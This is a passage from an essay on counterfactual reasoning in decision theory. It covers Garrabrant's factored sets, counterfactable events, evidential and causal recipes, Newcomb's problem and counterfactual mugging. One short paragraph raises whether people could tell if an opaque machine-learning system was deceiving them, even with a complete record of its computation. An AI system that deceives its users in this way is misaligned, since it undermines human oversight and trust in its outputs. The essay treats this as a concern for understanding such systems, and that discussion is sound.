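It does apply to an agent who is unsure what kind of predictor she faces in Newcomb's problem. The three-coin example models this if X is her choice, Y is the prediction and U₃ is 1 only 1% of the time. If U₁ = 0, U₂ is her choice and U₃ is the predictor's error. If U₁ = 1, U₂ is a disposition that the predictor reads perfectly, and U₃ is a slip that makes her depart from it. Her choice is strictly before the prediction when U₁ = 0 and strictly after it when U₁ = 1. In a model that covers both cases, the two are simultaneous, so the time order doesn't show that she faces no loop in either case.

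The order alone doesn't determine what she should do. Suppose she gives probability m to U₁ = 0, and believes that she would control U₂ in that case and only the slip otherwise. As with the near-copy of a program, she is weighing a sure $1,000 against a small chance of influencing $1,000,000, so she should take one box if m exceeds about 0.001. But this calculation depends on her belief about which factor she controls, and assumes that she could change that factor without changing the others.

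## Which events support a counterfactual

Any factors in a factored set can change while the others stay fixed, because every combination of factor values is a possible world. Garrabrant calls the operation that does this a chimera function, since it fuses parts of different worlds. It takes two worlds and a set of factors, and returns the world with those factors' values from the first world and all other values from the second. In the previous section, this operation produced HT from HH and TT.

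This gives a clear answer to "what if the first coin had landed tails?" We take the first coin from any world where it shows tails, and everything else from the actual world. But suppose both coins landed heads, and we ask what would have happened if the coins hadn't matched. Turning over either coin would produce a mismatch, and nothing in the question determines which one to turn.

Garrabrant proposes that many counterfactuals are unclear because their "if" part merges several different changes into one event, much like asking what would happen if someone went for a walk or read a book. The intervention do() has the same problem with "or", as described in the discussion of Lewis's closest worlds.

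### Counterfactable events

A variable is counterfactable if its value determines every factor in its history. With two coin flips, the result of the first coin is counterfactable, and so is the full result of both coins. Whether the coins match is not counterfactable, because its history contains both coins, and learning that they disagree does not determine the result of either one.

This requirement is often stricter than we need. If a bet pays out when exactly one coin shows heads, it doesn't matter which coin we turn over. Garrabrant therefore defines a weaker notion. Let W be a variable that contains everything we care about. An event is counterfactable relative to W if, given the event, the factors in its history are structurally independent of W. That is, once we know the event happened, further details about how it happened make no difference to W.

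| Had … | Possible worlds | Counterfactable relative to the number of heads | Counterfactable relative to the first coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first coin landed tails | TH, TT | yes | yes |
| both coins landed heads | HH | yes | yes |
| the coins disagreed | HT, TH | yes | no |
| the coins matched | HH, TT | no | no |

To evaluate a counterfactual of this kind, we take the factors in the event's history from any world where the event holds and the other factors from the actual world, then look up W in the resulting world. A third coin, if there is one, therefore stays as it landed. Garrabrant proves that the result is the same whichever world we choose where the event holds.

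The table also shows that one answer to a question can be counterfactable when the other is not. If the coins had disagreed, there would have been exactly one head, but if they had matched, there could have been none or two.

### Evidential and causal ways of adding detail

If an event is not counterfactable, Garrabrant suggests supposing a more specific event that is. The added detail may concern only factors in the original event's history, so a question about two coins can't turn into a question about the weather. Evidential and causal reasoning are then two ways of choosing the detail.

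The evidential recipe lists every way of setting the factors in the history that makes the event happen, and picks one at random according to its probability given the event. Suppose the first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The coins can disagree in two ways:

- First heads, second tails: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- First tails, second heads: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Dividing by the total, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If both coins landed heads, the recipe turns over the second coin with probability 0.9 and the first with probability 0.1. Its results match ordinary conditional probabilities when averaged over all the worlds we might start from.

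However, the recipe ignores how the two coins actually landed. Suppose the first landed tails and the second heads, so they already disagree. If we ask what would have happened had they disagreed, the recipe turns over both coins with probability 0.9. This breaks the law of composition from Halpern's list, by which supposing something already true changes nothing. The recipe gives the right averages for an evidential reasoner but is a poor guide to what would have happened in a particular case.

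The causal recipe requires a causal graph, which we turn into a factored set as described earlier. Each variable has one factor for each combination of values of its direct causes. To suppose that a variable has the value x, we set all of its factors to x. In the rain and sidewalk example, "the sidewalk is wet" becomes "the sidewalk would be wet whether or not it rained". This leaves the rain as it was, just as do() would. The recipe does not apply directly to the two coins, because no mechanism could make them disagree while each stayed as it landed.

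The recipes lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. In the version described earlier, the predictor reads dispositions perfectly but can't foresee slips. Half of all people are disposed to take one box, and slips happen 1% of the time.

| Recipe | What "she takes one box" becomes | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | She follows a disposition to take one box (probability 0.99), or acts against a disposition to take both (0.01) | $990,000 | $11,000 |
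| Causal | She takes one box whatever her disposition | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The recipes agree if the agent's options are already counterfactable relative to her utility. The details of how an option comes about then don't affect anything she cares about, so it doesn't matter which details a recipe adds. In the simplest case, each option is a value of one factor. Because the factors are independent, neither learning nor setting that factor's value changes the probabilities of the others. Garrabrant's result is about agents who choose a policy before they observe anything.

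One-boxers and two-boxers would still disagree. In the other version described earlier, where the predictor makes the errors, both recipes recommend taking one box. A two-boxer would answer that this is the wrong factored set, so the dispute would be about which factors to choose instead of which recipe.

### Two people who reason partly alike

Garrabrant defines the two recipes only to show that the framework can express them, and considers both wrong. Garrabrant thinks the right detail depends on how the agent actually reaches her decision. For example, suppose two people with similar psychology play a prisoner's dilemma. Each person's decision comes partly from reasoning that both of them do and partly from ways of thinking that only one of them has.

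In a small model, Alice and Bob each follow a shared line of reasoning with probability r and a private impulse otherwise. The shared reasoning and the two impulses are independent, and each favours cooperating with probability 1/2. The payoffs are again 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

Alice can cooperate for two reasons. If she follows the shared reasoning and it favours cooperation, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + r)/2. If she follows a private impulse, Bob still cooperates with probability 1/2. With r = 0.6, her expected payoffs are:

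| Detail added to Alice's act | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from the shared reasoning | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| It comes from a private impulse (same values as the causal recipe) | 1 | 2 |
| It could come from either, weighted by probability (evidential recipe) | 1.36 | 1.64 |

If Alice's present deliberation is the shared reasoning, she should cooperate, even though following either recipe would lead her to defect. If she is acting on a private impulse, she should defect. The event "Alice cooperates" doesn't distinguish these cases, so she has to know something about how her own mind works. Garrabrant expects it to be hard to tell how much of a decision comes from shared reasoning and how much from private impulse, and gives no method for working this out.

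### What an agent can take as given

An agent who deliberates also takes some facts as given. The definition of observation by Garrabrant, mentioned earlier, shows when this is safe. Let A be a variable whose values are the agent's options, E an event, and W everything she cares about. She observes E relative to W if two conditions hold:

1. A is structurally independent of whether E holds.
2. Given that E does not hold, A is structurally independent of W.

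She can then choose as though E were true, because she can't affect whether it is, and the cases where it is false don't affect the comparison between her options. The definition does not require E to be true.

For example, suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella if it rains. Her plan doesn't affect the weather, and on a dry day it makes no difference to anything she cares about, so she counts as observing rain. To observe the weather in general, she needs a policy that splits into a plan for rain and a plan for dry days, each of which matters only in the weather it is for.

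The first condition fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Let A be what she plans to do if the box is full. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the box is full with probability 0.99 if she plans to take it alone and 0.01 if she plans to take both, so A is not independent of whether the box is full. The second condition holds because A doesn't affect what she receives if the box is empty.

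As noted earlier, an evidential reasoner who sees the full box takes both boxes, because she regards doing so as evidence that the predictor made a mistake, not that the million has disappeared. On the definition above, her error comes earlier, when she treats the full box as a fact that her choice can't affect.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes a way to exploit the predictor. Suppose the agent has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to take one box only if the stock market rises that day. If she sees a full box, she can infer that the market will probably rise, and buy options beforehand. The factors that move the market are now among the causes of the box's contents. If the box is empty, she can bet on a fall, but only if her trading doesn't affect the market and she would have adopted the same rule on seeing a full box.

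The second condition fails in a problem that Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin and it lands tails. The predictor asks the agent for $100, and explains that if the coin had landed heads, she would have received $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

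and being unwilling is worth nothing. After the toss, paying only costs her $100.

Her plan for tails does not affect the coin, so the first condition holds. But if the coin lands heads, the plan determines whether she receives $10,000. She therefore does not observe tails in Garrabrant's sense, even though she knows the coin landed tails. She must also consider heads, which favours paying.

Someone who would refuse to pay can accept the definition and choose a different W. If the agent cares only about what she has when the coin lands tails, her plan does not affect W when the coin lands heads. Both conditions then hold, so she can take tails as given and keep her money. The definition therefore turns a dispute about rationality into one about whether she should still care about outcomes that she knows did not happen.

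The answer also depends on which of those outcomes she includes. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay the first. Let p be the probability of meeting the second predictor instead of the first. Being willing to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and being unwilling is worth p × $10,000. Being willing to pay is better only if p is below about 0.33.

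### Histories that reach far into the past

In a small example we can list the factors in an event's history, but real events have enormous histories. Light can cross the Earth in far less than a day, so almost anything that happened on Earth before yesterday could have influenced last night's weather. To make "there was a snowstorm in Vermont last night" counterfactable, we might have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some earlier time. If we instead hold the previous day's weather fixed, we are imagining a storm that this weather did not produce.

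*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* points out that one kind of counterfactual is always well defined: we can replace one chunk of atoms with another and use the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. But people normally change a variable in their heads, such as yesterday's weather, and work out the consequences. Supposing that there was a snowstorm yesterday doesn't specify which of the many possible arrangements of atoms to use.

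Garrabrant replies that an agent can condition on what she already knows. For example, two prisoners can condition on everything that happened before their captors put them in separate cells, which leaves much smaller histories. A high-level model of the world also gives events smaller histories than a model of every atom. Counterfactability can also be a matter of degree, because adding details to an event can bring it closer to the required independence even if it never becomes fully independent.

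These suggestions still need exact definitions, and the later paper by Garrabrant and colleagues does not define counterfactuals. Conditioning can also make histories larger, as it does when two coins are known to match. Knowing that the prisoners once gave the same answer to a question could therefore link Alice's private factors to Bob's.

Even with smaller histories, the theory would still be incomplete, because it has no rule for choosing which details of an event to specify. Every event that could go either way has at least one counterfactable version, which we can get by specifying all the factors in its history, but it usually has several. If the agent is a deterministic program, like the FairBots, there is also no factor to change unless the model includes logically impossible worlds.

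The most detailed version is not always the most useful. Garrabrant applies the same idea to an opaque machine-learning system whose output leaves out some of what went into it. Ideally, the output would contain everything from its history that matters to the people using it. A commenter objects that a complete record of the computation would meet this condition, but people still wouldn't know how to use it to tell whether the system was deceiving them. Garrabrant agrees, and says that people's understanding of the output has to include the relevant detail.

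### How much depends on the map

Factored sets leave the modeller to choose the factors, the possible worlds and what to care about. This raises the question of whether counterfactuals describe the world or only someone's "map" of it. John Wentworth discusses this in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, using the example of a 1,000-ohm resistor with 1 volt across it and a current of 1 milliamp through it. The power supply may keep either the voltage or the current constant. The actual voltage and current are the same in both cases, but the counterfactuals differ. If the resistance were twice as large, a constant-voltage supply would give half the current, while a constant-current supply would give twice the voltage.

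This difference is in the circuits as well as in our model of them, since anyone can test it by swapping the resistor. The example also fits Garrabrant's account. With a constant-voltage supply, the factors are the voltage and the resistance, so "had the current been half as large" doesn't specify which of them changed. With a constant-current supply, the current is a factor, so the phrase describes a counterfactable event.

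Wentworth thinks the choice of which counterfactual questions a model should answer belongs mainly to the map, though the world makes some choices more natural than others. A few facts about each component of a circuit are enough to answer many questions about voltage and current, but they don't help predict the circuit's mass or the number of protons in a wire. A commenter objects that if nobody swaps the resistor, the claim that someone could is another counterfactual. Wentworth concedes that counterfactuals ultimately belong in the map, but adds that a map has to match the territory to be useful, which leaves much less freedom than one might expect.

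We can also choose how much an imagined world has in common with the actual one. Park and colleagues consider a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether she would have passed if someone had forced her to attend, or if we had observed her attending, in which case she might also have been a keener student. Their framework describes the actual and imagined worlds with one joint probability distribution, in which the two can be independent, perfectly synchronised or anything in between.

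The accounts of Lewis and Pearl instead require the two worlds to be as similar as possible apart from the change. The chimera function similarly keeps factors outside the event's history at their actual values. Even a coin tossed later keeps its actual result, whereas a modeller using Park and colleagues' framework could toss it afresh.

There may also be more than one legitimate kind of counterfactual. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes argues that we should distinguish counterfactuals about what we can control from those we use to reason from evidence. On this view, accounts like Lewis's have problems because they use one relation for both purposes. If that is right, the causal and evidential recipes may answer different questions, and it would be a mistake to look for one correct refinement of every event. An agent would still need to know which kind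 of counterfactual to use when choosing.

### Whether counterfactuals are circular

Chris Leong argues in *The Nature of Counterfactuals* that any justification of counterfactuals is circular. Since few people believe, as Lewis did, that all possible worlds exist, Leong concludes that we construct counterfactuals, and that we do so because they are useful. We could construct absurd ones, such as that the world would explode if we published an essay. We don't, because we think agents who reasoned this way would do badly. But to judge that, we have to compare what would happen to agents who reason in different ways, which already uses counterfactuals.

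The circle also makes it hard to correct a bad choice of possible worlds. An agent judges other agents using the set of worlds it has settled on, so it will normally conclude that those who use the same set choose well, and that those who use another set do worse whenever the difference matters.

Leong regards a circular justification as better than none, and thinks evidence can still change our starting assumptions, as relativity changed our ideas of space and time. But Leong admits not knowing how to develop this into a concrete theory. The circularity may not be unique to counterfactuals, since we also have to use logic to defend logic. And even if we need counterfactuals to justify our use of them, we may still be able to define them in other terms. Pearl's procedure, for example, specifies exactly how to calculate a counterfactual once we have the equations, though not which equations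 to use for an agent whose choice someone has predicted.

*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a reply by the writer tailcalled, offers a less circular starting point. It holds that causation is real, but that people made up counterfactuals to summarise it. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some reproduce more than others, so the comparison is between actual organisms rather than imagined ones. Those whose reasoning fitted the causal structure of their surroundings became common. This account of why humans use counterfactuals does not have to start by assuming that agents who use them would do better. Tailcalled concedes that some circularity may return when we say that these organisms spread because of how they reasoned.

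The reply also sketches a proof that if someone selects programs by the results they produce, the best ones act as causal decision theory recommends. A commenter objects that comparing how well decision theories perform already requires a decision theory. The proof assumes that a program affects the world only through its outputs. If others can read its code, it can face problems like Newcomb's, where causal decision theory fails by the reply's own account.
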